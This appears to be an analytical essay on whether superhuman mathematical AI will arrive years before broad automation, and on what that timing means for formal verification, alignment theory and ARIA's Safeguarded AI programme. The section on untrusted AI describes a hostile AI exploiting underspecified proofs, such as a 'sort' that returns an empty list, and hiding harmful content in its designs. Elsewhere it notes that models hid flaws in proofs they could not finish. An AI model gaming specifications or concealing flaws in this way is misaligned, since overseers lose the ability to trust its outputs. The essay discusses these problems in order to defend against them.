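In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton wrote that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI might be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. He considered such mathematical ability a serious possibility within four to eight years, between 2029 and 2033. Hilton is a former set theorist who works at ARC, which does theoretical research on AI safety. He helped create GSM8K, a 2021 test of school mathematics that was essentially obsolete by the end of 2023.

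He used "vastly superhuman" to mean that the AI returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem for which a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, so the AI would be about 10,000 times as fast. Routine formalization is much easier, because somebody has already found the proof. He expected world output to keep growing by less than 10% a year during this period.

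Hilton's forecast is conditional because it excludes scenarios where AI speeds up AI research so much that everything arrives together, and scenarios where a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown prevents both superhuman mathematics and broad automation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were a 40% chance of one of these scenarios happening by 2033, and a 60% chance of a long gap otherwise, the overall chance of a long gap would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

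A year later, in *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. He now thought AI would probably be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade. He was less definite about building new theories and explaining mathematics to people.

### Why mathematics might come first

Hilton's main reason is that a program can easily check formal proofs, which are either valid or not. Superhuman AI took relatively little research in board games and video games, where a program can likewise score every attempt. AI had also gone from struggling with school mathematics to an olympiad gold medal in four years, and he thought automatic checking explained much of that progress.

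To become superhuman, an AI has to practise on problems that people haven't solved, and something has to check its answers. It can't become superhuman just by copying human solutions. Hilton thought that unsolved problems and a way to check answers would probably be sufficient, given enough computing power.

The first is automatic problem generation. The problems have to cover the mathematics that people care about and get harder in small steps, because a system learns very little from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success. A thousand attempts at an easier variation that it solves once in a hundred attempts would produce about ten.

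The second is reliable translation from ordinary language into formal language. Without it, a system might learn to write solutions that fool its checker. Hilton doubted that anyone could check informal proofs robustly enough at a superhuman level, but he also doubted that purely formal practice could capture which problems mathematicians find interesting. He called translation "basically a coding problem" and thought it wasn't far beyond the models of 2025.

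In Hilton's account, good autoformalization comes before superhuman mathematics and helps to produce it. The formalizations of 2026 fit that order fairly well. The translations may not need to be very accurate for this, since AlphaProof learned well from translations that were often wrong.

Daniel Reeves holds a more general version of this view. In December 2025, *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, argued that AI will beat people at any task with sufficiently clear success criteria. One of his examples is a puzzle about a swimmer trying to leave a round lake without meeting a man who runs along the shore. Three leading models found a strategy that works if the swimmer has 1/(π + 1), or about 24%, of the runner's speed. A cleverer path needs only about 22%. The models missed that path at first but found it after a single piece of feedback,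 that a better answer existed. A system training with a proof checker gets feedback on every attempt.

### Why other work might come later

In 2025 Hilton found AI unimpressive at managing a small business compared with doing mathematics. He placed programming somewhere in between. It had improved about as fast as mathematics, or a little more slowly, but he thought most of the progress came from tasks that are easy to check, with some carry-over to other tasks.

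Where that carry-over is too weak, companies may have to collect feedback from the real world. This is slower than in mathematics, where an AI can try a thousand proofs in an afternoon and find out which ones work, because learning from a thousand attempts at running a shop for a year would take a year and a thousand shops. Hilton thought it might take several years to build the infrastructure for this kind of training, whereas nearly everything needed for mathematics already existed. He therefore thought a lag of two to five years or more was quite plausible.

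His last argument extrapolates revenue. He put AI companies' revenue at around 0.01% of world output in 2025. OpenAI projected that its own would grow tenfold in four years. If the whole industry did that twice, the result for 2033 would be

```
0.01% × 10 × 10 = 1% of world output
```

Hilton called this very bullish by ordinary standards, and he doubted that AI would be automating more than a few percent of the economy by then. The calculation is the weakest part of his case, partly because it depends heavily on its starting point. He also described the revenue as "tens of billions of dollars", and $30 billion would be about 0.026% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. Starting there gives 2.6% instead of 1%. If customers paid only a fifth of what the AI's work was worth to them, the work would be worth 13% of world output. A young industry can also grow faster than the calculation's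 rate of about 78% a year.

### L Rudolf L's scenario

Hilton left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. The blogger L Rudolf L included it in the detailed scenario *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), which still has a long gap between AI mastering formal mathematics and automating most work.

In the scenario, AI wins olympiad gold easily and Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 or 2026. By 2027, scientists hand nearly all the mathematics in their work to AI. Around 2030, AI is "incomprehensibly superhuman" at mathematics and code, but only roughly human-level at long tasks where it isn't clear what counts as success. People still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments.

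In the scenario, AI also does AI research from 2028, but this doesn't close the gap quickly. The research depends on expensive experiments, and the AI researchers are vastly superhuman at short tasks but don't seem vastly better than people at judging which research is worth doing. One reader asked why AI would still lack long-term planning in the early 2030s, since people can do it and companies would have every reason to teach it to AI. Another objection was that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the automated researchers. L Rudolf L replied that AI does keep getting smarter in the scenario, but that a lack of intelligence no longer limits most things.

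Much of the delay comes from organizations rather than from AI. By the late 2020s, office workers mostly oversee AI systems, and many do only a few hours of real work a day. Their employers keep them because the companies are profitable, managers like large teams, and nobody is sure which employees hold essential knowledge. Some governments require companies to keep people involved. The American economy grows 5% a year in 2031 and 2032, which is fast but well below Hilton's limit of 10%.

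There could be two gaps, one between AI mastering formal mathematics and being able to do most work, and another between having that ability and being widely used for that work. Hilton argued mainly for the first, and L Rudolf L described both.

The scenario's predictions about mathematics have been fairly accurate so far. AI did solve Millennium Prize problems in 2026, although the solutions came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

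### Could mathematical skill close the gap?

The most detailed reply to Hilton came from a commenter who was apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He doubted that AI needed formal proofs to become superhuman at mathematics. He guessed that the 2025 olympiad results came from models getting better at checking *informal* proofs, which is also how human mathematicians have improved over the centuries. If so, the same checking methods might carry over to software engineering and other informal work that is fairly easy to check. The statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gives this view some support, since it attributes the company's result to general-purpose training and longer reasoning.

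Hilton agreed that formal proofs hadn't driven those results, but thought training still relied on problems with known answers, which run out once AI goes beyond what people can solve. He thought learning from informal proofs alone was possible in principle, but that machine learning is less robust than people, and that AI was already better with proof assistants than most mathematicians. He wasn't confident about this. He also expected software tasks that are easy to check to stay close to mathematics, but thought most jobs weren't like that.

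Another commenter argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The reason is the Curry–Howard correspondence, according to which certain proofs *are* programs. In Lean, for example, one can prove that every natural number has a larger one by writing a function that finds it:

```
def larger (n : ℕ) : { m : ℕ // n < m } :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
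```

The function takes n and returns n + 1, together with a proof that this is larger. Anyone who can prove every theorem of this kind can also write the matching program. But the first line has to state exactly what the program should do. A lot of commercial programming consists of finding out what the customer wants, which the correspondence doesn't help with.

Greenblatt's other objection is harder to answer. He thought that Hilton's argument might depend heavily on the decision to ignore faster AI research. An AI that was superhuman at every easily checked task could probably do much of the engineering in AI research. He guessed that fully automating that engineering, which would also require skill at some informal tasks, would make AI progress about three times as fast. A five-year lag would then shrink to about 20 months. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he added that AI research is "pretty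 verifiable" and that companies are trying especially hard to automate it.

Greenblatt still accepted that Hilton's several-year gap was plausible, and was more confident that there would be a period when AI is superhuman at mathematics but can't yet fully automate AI research. Hilton conceded that AI research might differ from the rest of the economy.

Superhuman mathematics might also help AI research directly. Rafael Proença suggested that it could produce a theory of why deep learning works, letting researchers design networks from principles instead of by trial and error. In *Prediction on mathematics and AI*, Lovre expected superhuman pure mathematicians first and superhuman machine-learning scientists soon afterwards, because he thought mathematical ability would generalize far.

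The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a different reason to expect a short gap. He wrote in July 2025 that AI probably couldn't yet do good mathematical research for many of the same reasons it couldn't do many other jobs, such as poor long-term planning, inconsistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. If he was right, an AI that could do such research would have overcome much of what kept it out of other work. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that mathematicians might be "the canaries in the coal mine" and that AI companies chose mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence.

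AI has since done a lot of mathematics that would have taken people months or years, but this doesn't settle Litt's point. Proof checkers and shared platforms may have let AI agents, like those in the Fermat run, succeed despite still planning poorly. Few office jobs can be divided into thousands of small parts that can each be checked automatically.

### Reeves's market

Reeves set up a Manifold market on a version of this question, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet*. It resolves YES if AI can solve any mathematical problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists could solve. The AI must also be faster and cheaper than the best people, but it doesn't need the judgment to choose good research questions. The market is void if AGI comes first, which Reeves defines as AI that automates essentially all the work people can do remotely.

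Reeves bet against it himself when the price was around 50%, which he thought was too high. In October 2025 the price was 19%, with 87 traders. A void market pays nobody, so that is the chance of superhuman mathematics *if* AGI doesn't come first. Suppose that traders saw a 10% chance of AGI coming first. Then the probabilities would be

```
superhuman mathematics first:  0.90 × 0.19 ≈ 17%
neither before 2030:           0.90 × 0.81 ≈ 73%
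AGI first:                                   10%
```

This does little to contradict Hilton, because the market covers only the first few months of his period from 2029 to 2033. A trader who expected superhuman mathematics in 2031 and broad automation in 2036 would fully agree with him and still bet on NO.

Some bets against it also relied on a view of AI that soon became outdated. In 2025, one trader who bet heavily on NO thought language models had no chance of acing the US math olympiad within a year, and that only specialized systems such as AlphaProof might do it. That summer, OpenAI's language model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

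The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't automatically resolve the market. Under Reeves's rules, if an AI solved a famous open problem but often failed at problems that amateurs can do, he would ask whether a person with the same abilities would count as the greatest mathematical problem-solver of all time.

### The evidence by December 2026

AI's mathematical results are well ahead of what Hilton's original dates suggest. The Algorithmic Bridge lists several. A disproof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, open for 30 years, was announced on July 23, 2026, and the 153-year-old Maxwell's conjecture turned out to be false a week later. OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems on August 1, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In July 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility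 that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder than Hilton's definition requires, since mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. But his definition also requires speed and reliability, and famous successes are poor evidence of reliability. No company has published how often its AI solves a problem that a mathematician could solve in ten years.

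There is much less sign of broad automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This was at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI had taken over a tenth of all working hours during that year, and the remaining hours had produced everything else as before, output per hour would have risen by

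```
1 / 0.9 − 1 ≈ 11%
```

So AI can't have replaced anything like a tenth of the country's labor that year, unless something else held productivity back a great deal. The figure is only indirect evidence about the gap, because it depends on how much companies use AI, not on what AI can do. In L Rudolf L's scenario, AI can do most office work while the staff stay on the payroll, so output per hour rises slowly. Productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and statisticians may miss some of the benefits, such as better software at the same price.

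Greenblatt's objection depends on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the evidence on that conflicts. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

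At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI might be doing a lot of the work just to keep progress on its usual trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, or have been promoting the company. In August, the technology site TNW still described recursive self-improvement as "a research hope".

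The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster research is going. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company's coding agent appeared, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Suppose that programming used to take up 40% of a research project (an invented figure) and is now eight times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of only

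```
1 / (0.60 + 0.40 / 8) ≈ 1.5
```

To reach Greenblatt's factor of three, AI would have to take over at least two thirds of the work, including some of the planning and waiting for experiments.

AI can also work for longer without help than it used to. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the tasks it could complete grew from about 30 seconds of a person's work in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark points out that many of an AI researcher's tasks take only a few hours. But these measurements come mostly from software tasks that a program can grade, so they may be weak evidence of how well AI can manage staff or negotiate a contract. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton also thought it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to the idea that such measurements already show faster-than-exponential growth.

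The evidence fits the early part of a long gap between AI mastering formal mathematics and automating most work, but it fits a short gap equally well. Productivity and lab progress could look much as they do now even if broad automation were only two years away. AI's fast progress in mathematics lengthens the gap if the rest of Hilton's timetable holds, but it may equally mean that AI is improving faster in general and that the rest will come early too.

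### What to watch before 2030

The best evidence would come from testing AI on mathematics and other work at the same time. Mathematicians could write 200 new problems, keep the solutions secret, and give an AI two hours for each, counting every failure. Meanwhile, independent judges could compare AI with experienced staff on office projects that last several months and have no automatic score. These tests would measure ability directly, without waiting for companies to adopt AI.

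AI research will provide an earlier clue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company is working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). If it arrives and AI progress stays on trend, Greenblatt's objection will look much weaker.

| What to watch | Would favor a gap of several years | Would favor a short gap |
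|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side tests | AI solves nearly every mathematical problem but does badly on long office projects | Both scores reach expert level within a year or so of each other |
| Automated AI researchers | They work, but experiments and computing power keep progress on trend | AI progress becomes several times faster |
| Training for hard-to-check work | Each type of job needs its own slow, costly data | Skills from mathematics and code carry over |
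| US output per hour | Grows by a few percent a year | Grows by 10% or more for several years |
| AI companies' revenue | Grows by about 78% a year or less | Grows much faster for several years |

The last two rows are the weakest because slow adoption could hide a short gap in ability, so fast growth in them would be more informative than slow growth. A catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown would leave the question open, since either could stop both kinds of progress before anyone learned how far apart they were.

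## What does the timing mean for efforts to steer AI development?

If AI masters formal mathematics well before it can do most other work, there will be some years when proofs are easy to produce and the most dangerous AI systems don't exist yet. People could use that time to secure software, and perhaps to make progress on the theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Easier proofs would help much less with most other AI risks, because nobody can yet state in formal language what to prove.

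Using the time this way is an example of differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its supporters assume that a dangerous technology will probably arrive, and try to change which other technologies exist when it does. Suppose that cheap AI hacking tools would arrive in 2030 and software that resists them in 2031. A project that brought both forward by two years would achieve nothing by this standard, because defenders would still be a year behind. If it instead brought the software forward by two years and the tools by only six months, defenders would be half a year ahead.

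Mathematical AI could have either effect, since it might speed up AI research as well as defenses against AI.

### Faster alignment theory

Routine formalization helps alignment theorists mainly with proofs. For example, a theorist might ask under what conditions an AI system would let people switch it off. To get from that question to a safer system, the theorist has to define the system and its off switch mathematically, conjecture a theorem about them and prove it. Engineers then have to build a real system that meets the theorem's assumptions.

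*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, urged theorists to get ready at once. Its author expected that within months AI would write near-superhuman Lean proofs but still be fairly poor at long-term planning. The post therefore advised theorists to agree on formal definitions and prepare 100 to 1,000 questions each, so that nobody would waste a week or two deciding what to ask. It also advised them to insist on machine-checked proofs, because models tended to hide the flaws in proofs they couldn't finish.

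The post's author, an undergraduate, estimated that theorists had two to three months to prepare, though one commenter thought the period could easily last several years. The author then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that hardly anyone had formalized the objects the questions would be about, such as computational complexity and Nash equilibria (stable outcomes of strategic games). A project to formalize them soon grew too big for one student.

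This obstacle is smaller now that AI agents can write missing definitions, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But number theorists had long agreed on what those definitions should be. Alignment theorists still disagree about what "agent" or "deception" should mean, so an AI has no textbook definition to follow, and a reviewer has little to compare its version with.

Faster proofs may also save less time than hoped. A commenter on Hilton's post *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* had the impression from mathematicians that the hard part was deciding what to prove. But Hilton expected superhuman math AI to speed up math-heavy alignment research significantly, despite possible "philosophical hurdles", and said AI was already helping in his own work.

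Theorists could save more time by changing how they work. For instance, they could test twenty rival definitions in an afternoon and throw out the ones with absurd consequences. AlphaProof did something similar for Kontorovich when it refuted his faulty statements.

Applying a theorem to an actual AI system is harder. A maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's numbers as exact doesn't solve the problem, because computers round them and a proof about exact numbers may fail for rounded ones. A theorem about an idealized agent could still guide people designing a system, but it wouldn't certify the system they build.

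### Software that resists attack

Verifying software is the most promising use of easily produced proofs, because a program follows exact rules that people can state formally. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, makes this case in its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). An attacker who can only send data to a computer has to find an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers specify everything the program may do, and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists.

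People have already done this by hand. In DARPA's HACMS programme, formally verified vehicle software withstood intense attacks by hired experts, even on a piloted helicopter. But the work is very slow. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify. At 2,000 hours a year, that is

```
27 × 2,000 hours / 9,300 lines ≈ 5.8 hours per line
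```

AI is making this much cheaper. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in which language models had to write programs and proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. AI has become far better at Lean since then, so the Lean figure is probably out of date. However, the models started from finished specifications, which most real software doesn't have.

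A verified program can still fail because of something its specification leaves out. The compiler may add a bug, the processor may leak secrets, or an employee may give away a password. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years of work. ARIA would like to extend the proofs down to the hardware, but the behavior of a processor's instructions is usually described only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, which somebody would first have to formalize.

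ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on tricking people or tampering with suppliers, so perfect code could prevent at most that share. ARIA values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, based on an estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020. That would have been more than 7% of world output, which is hard to believe. The real benefit is probably much smaller, though still large.

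AI could strengthen or weaken cryptography. It can help prove that a program carries out an encryption method correctly. But most methods in common use are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, and an AI that is very good at mathematics might find a quick solution. Defenders would benefit from that discovery only if they made it first and replaced the weak methods before attackers found the same solution.

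### Getting useful work out of untrusted AI

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so developers could ask an AI they don't trust for a program and a proof that it meets a specification, then run the program only if a proof checker accepts the proof. ARIA sums this up as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Proof checkers can contain flaws, so it would be wise to use more than one.

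The bigger danger is a specification that asks for too little. Suppose that a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but requires only that the result be in order:

```
def bad_sort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem bad_sort_in_order (xs : List ℕ) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (bad_sort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

This program throws the numbers away and returns an empty list, which counts as being in order, so the proof is valid. The customer should also have required the result to contain the same numbers as the original list. A human programmer would understand that without being told, but a hostile AI might search for such gaps in the requirements, and a large system could have many of them.

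The safest arrangement is also the least useful. If people choose a theorem in advance, and a program checks the AI's proof and then deletes it, the AI has hardly any way to influence them, but they learn only that the theorem is true. They would get much more from an AI that suggests its own definitions and designs, but they would have to judge those suggestions themselves, and a hostile AI could hide something harmful in them.

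Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme on AI and formal proof, expects the problem to grow as AI writes more of the proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, she writes that as this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. She also points out that outsiders such as regulators need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

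### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers hope to prove much more than the correctness of software. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people could trust machines to design and carry out actions if each action came with a machine-checkable proof of safety. They expected AI progress in theorem proving to make such proofs increasingly routine.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to the AI's commands. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the AI stays within that limit, and this is where mathematical AI would help most.

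Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs will tell us little about the real world. One of his examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of that risk would reduce the failure rate from 50% to

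```
0.50 × (1 − 0.20) = 40%
```

For some of the worst risks, nobody has a usable world model. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The FAR.AI speaker thought that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

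A commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the one researchers had made. One of the researchers' proposals was a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is much easier to specify, because a machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. It would be a useful safeguard, though it would miss dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

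The critics are right about risks such as disinformation, because better provers won't supply the missing world models. Dickson notes that a chatbot's developer can't know whose minds to model, since anyone might see its answers. The case against proofs is weaker for power grids and other engineered systems, whose operators already rely on mathematical models. A proof based on such a model can still be useful if the operators know roughly how wrong the model can be. Dickson also expects advanced AI to arrive too late to help much with the modeling. If so, most of these real-world guarantees would remain unattainable even with an early formalizer.

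### Why ARIA dropped its machine-learning team

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme illustrates how the expected timing of AI progress can change what a funder should pay for. Its original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only within agreed limits. For a power grid, for example, experts and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a set of safety requirements. They would then train an AI controller and have another AI prove an upper limit on the chance that the controller breaks the requirements. A program would check the proof. If the main controller failed the safety check, a more cautious backup would take over.

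David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped this would change the politics of AI. He thought rival developers might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems if the approach could make powerful AI safe in under 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that June, offered £18 million to a single British non-profit for the machine-learning part. The non-profit's team would work under tight security until the end of 2027, adapting leading AI models to build world models, reason consistently about them, verify safety and train controllers. ARIA asked applicants to predict their progress and to account for general improvements in AI, so it already knew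 general models might catch up.

Applications were due on October 1, 2025, but ARIA never chose a winner. It announced the cancellation in November with an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because he expected many of the abilities it would develop "to come online soon by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested cancelling right away.

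Some hypothetical dates illustrate the reasoning. If the team had finished at the end of 2027 and general models had matched its work in mid-2028, ARIA would have paid £18 million for a six-month lead. If general models had matched it by mid-2027, ARIA would have gained no lead for its money.

The 2026 results support ARIA's decision on proofs, since the best general agent with good Lean tools gained only a little from a specially trained helper. There is much less evidence that general AI models can build trustworthy models of a power grid or train provably safe controllers. Those tasks were a large part of the team's job, so ARIA was also betting that general models would learn to do them.

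ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. In 2026 it also dropped a planned funding round for applications such as power grids and supply chains, and switched to cybersecurity. According to its programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, fast AI progress had disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The plan has changed from controlling the most powerful AI to mostly protecting society from what other people's AI might do.

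The new cybersecurity call has a budget of £20 million. Three to six teams will each spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of security software. An independent team will then attack it for a week, and the builders will spend the eighth week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. According to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has not yet announced the successful applicants, so it is too early to say how well the new approach works.

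One part of the new plan may conflict with differential technological development. ARIA wants AI companies to train their models on its tools and examples, which Dalrymple calls a "win-win" because better models make the tools more useful. But a model that learns to verify software may also get better at attacking it. The extra harm is probably small, since the companies already train their models on formal proofs.

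### Should safety researchers build mathematical AI?

Hilton considered a similar question for individual researchers. He thought working on superhuman mathematical AI was "mildly preferable" to working on other AI capabilities. But it wouldn't be his first choice for most people with the right skills, unless they were set on capabilities work.

He worried that work on mathematical AI would speed up the rest of AI. Mathematical skill might transfer to other tasks, but he gave this little weight, because specialized mathematical ability transfers poorly in people and transfer is usually worse in machine learning. He was more concerned that the work would produce research discoveries and publicity that help companies develop other abilities. But that is true of most capabilities research, so it is little reason to avoid mathematics in particular.

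In its favor, he thought the science it makes possible would be more defensive than average, citing formal verification and alignment theory as examples. He also thought companies had strong reasons to build mathematical AI whatever any one researcher decided, so joining the effort would change little, for better or worse. ARIA reached much the same conclusion about its machine-learning team a few months later.

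One reader replied to Hilton that it would be "one of the saddest ways we would die" if too few mathematicians used AI to work on alignment in the next two to three years. This is compatible with Hilton's advice, which was about who should build mathematical AI, not who should use it. A mathematician can leave the development to companies and spend the time writing definitions and questions for alignment theory.

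The FAR.AI speaker welcomed AI that writes verified software but rejected it as a substitute for other safety work. Ordinary, explicit programs probably can't compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using unverified models for them. Restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't help for long either, because anyone could put such a system in a loop that prompts it for the next action and then carries it out. This is a serious objection because it would hold even if every verified program worked perfectly.

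### What to do in each case

The value of early formalization depends on how long it takes to protect something. Suppose that a piece of critical software needs a year to specify, three years to prove correct by hand and a year and a half to install wherever it is needed. (These numbers are invented.) If AI cuts the proving to about a month, the total falls from 5.5 years to

```
1 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 2.6 years
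```

and to 1.6 years if the specification is ready when the AI arrives. AI might speed up the other steps too, but people still have to review the specification, and organizations are often slow to replace software that works.

*Formalization arrives years before broadly capable AI.* A five-year gap would leave time to do everything in order, even without preparation. Funders could pay for slow work, such as formal descriptions of processors, shared libraries of specifications, and long projects in alignment theory. Researchers could attempt harder specifications, including models of physical systems, and learn from several failures. Funding a specialized prover would make sense if companies weren't already building one, because getting it sooner would lengthen the gap.

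*Routine formalization arrives inside general models that still lag in other areas.* This is closest to the situation in 2026. Defenders have less time because the same models help attackers. ARIA reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most secure operating systems. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. If much more dangerous AI follows two years later, the software in the example is protected in time only if its specification already exists.

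A funder in this case should leave building provers to AI companies and pay for what those companies have less reason to supply, such as specifications, independent attacks on verified software, and help for organizations that want to install it. Alignment theorists should write their definitions and lists of questions now, and test them on each new model.

If *everything arrives together*, there will be almost no time to use routine AI proofs before AI becomes dangerous in other ways, so only preparations made in advance will help. The most useful preparations would be specifications for a few critical systems, such as those that isolate AI models from the internet, and rules that forbid installing AI-written code in those systems without a checked proof that it meets the specification. But most of the danger would come from actions that nobody can specify formally. Funders should therefore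 put most of their money into testing and monitoring AI systems directly, and researchers shouldn't plan a career around having a long period to use such proofs.

| Project | Formalization years ahead | Inside general models | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a specialized prover | Useful if companies aren't doing it | Little lasting advantage | Little lasting advantage |
| Specify critical software | Useful, even if started late | Urgent | Useful only if finished in advance |
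| Write definitions and questions for alignment theory | Useful, with time for revisions | Urgent | Little time to use them |
| Model power grids and similar systems | Worth a long effort | Worth trying where good models exist | Probably too late |
| Test and monitor AI without proofs | Useful | Necessary | Most important |

A funder who can't tell which of the three cases is coming should start with the specifications for critical software, because they take a long time to write and could help in all of them. It also makes sense to commit money in short stages, as ARIA now does with its eight-week cycles. In 2025 ARIA planned to give one team £18 million for two years of work, but changed its mind before the work began.
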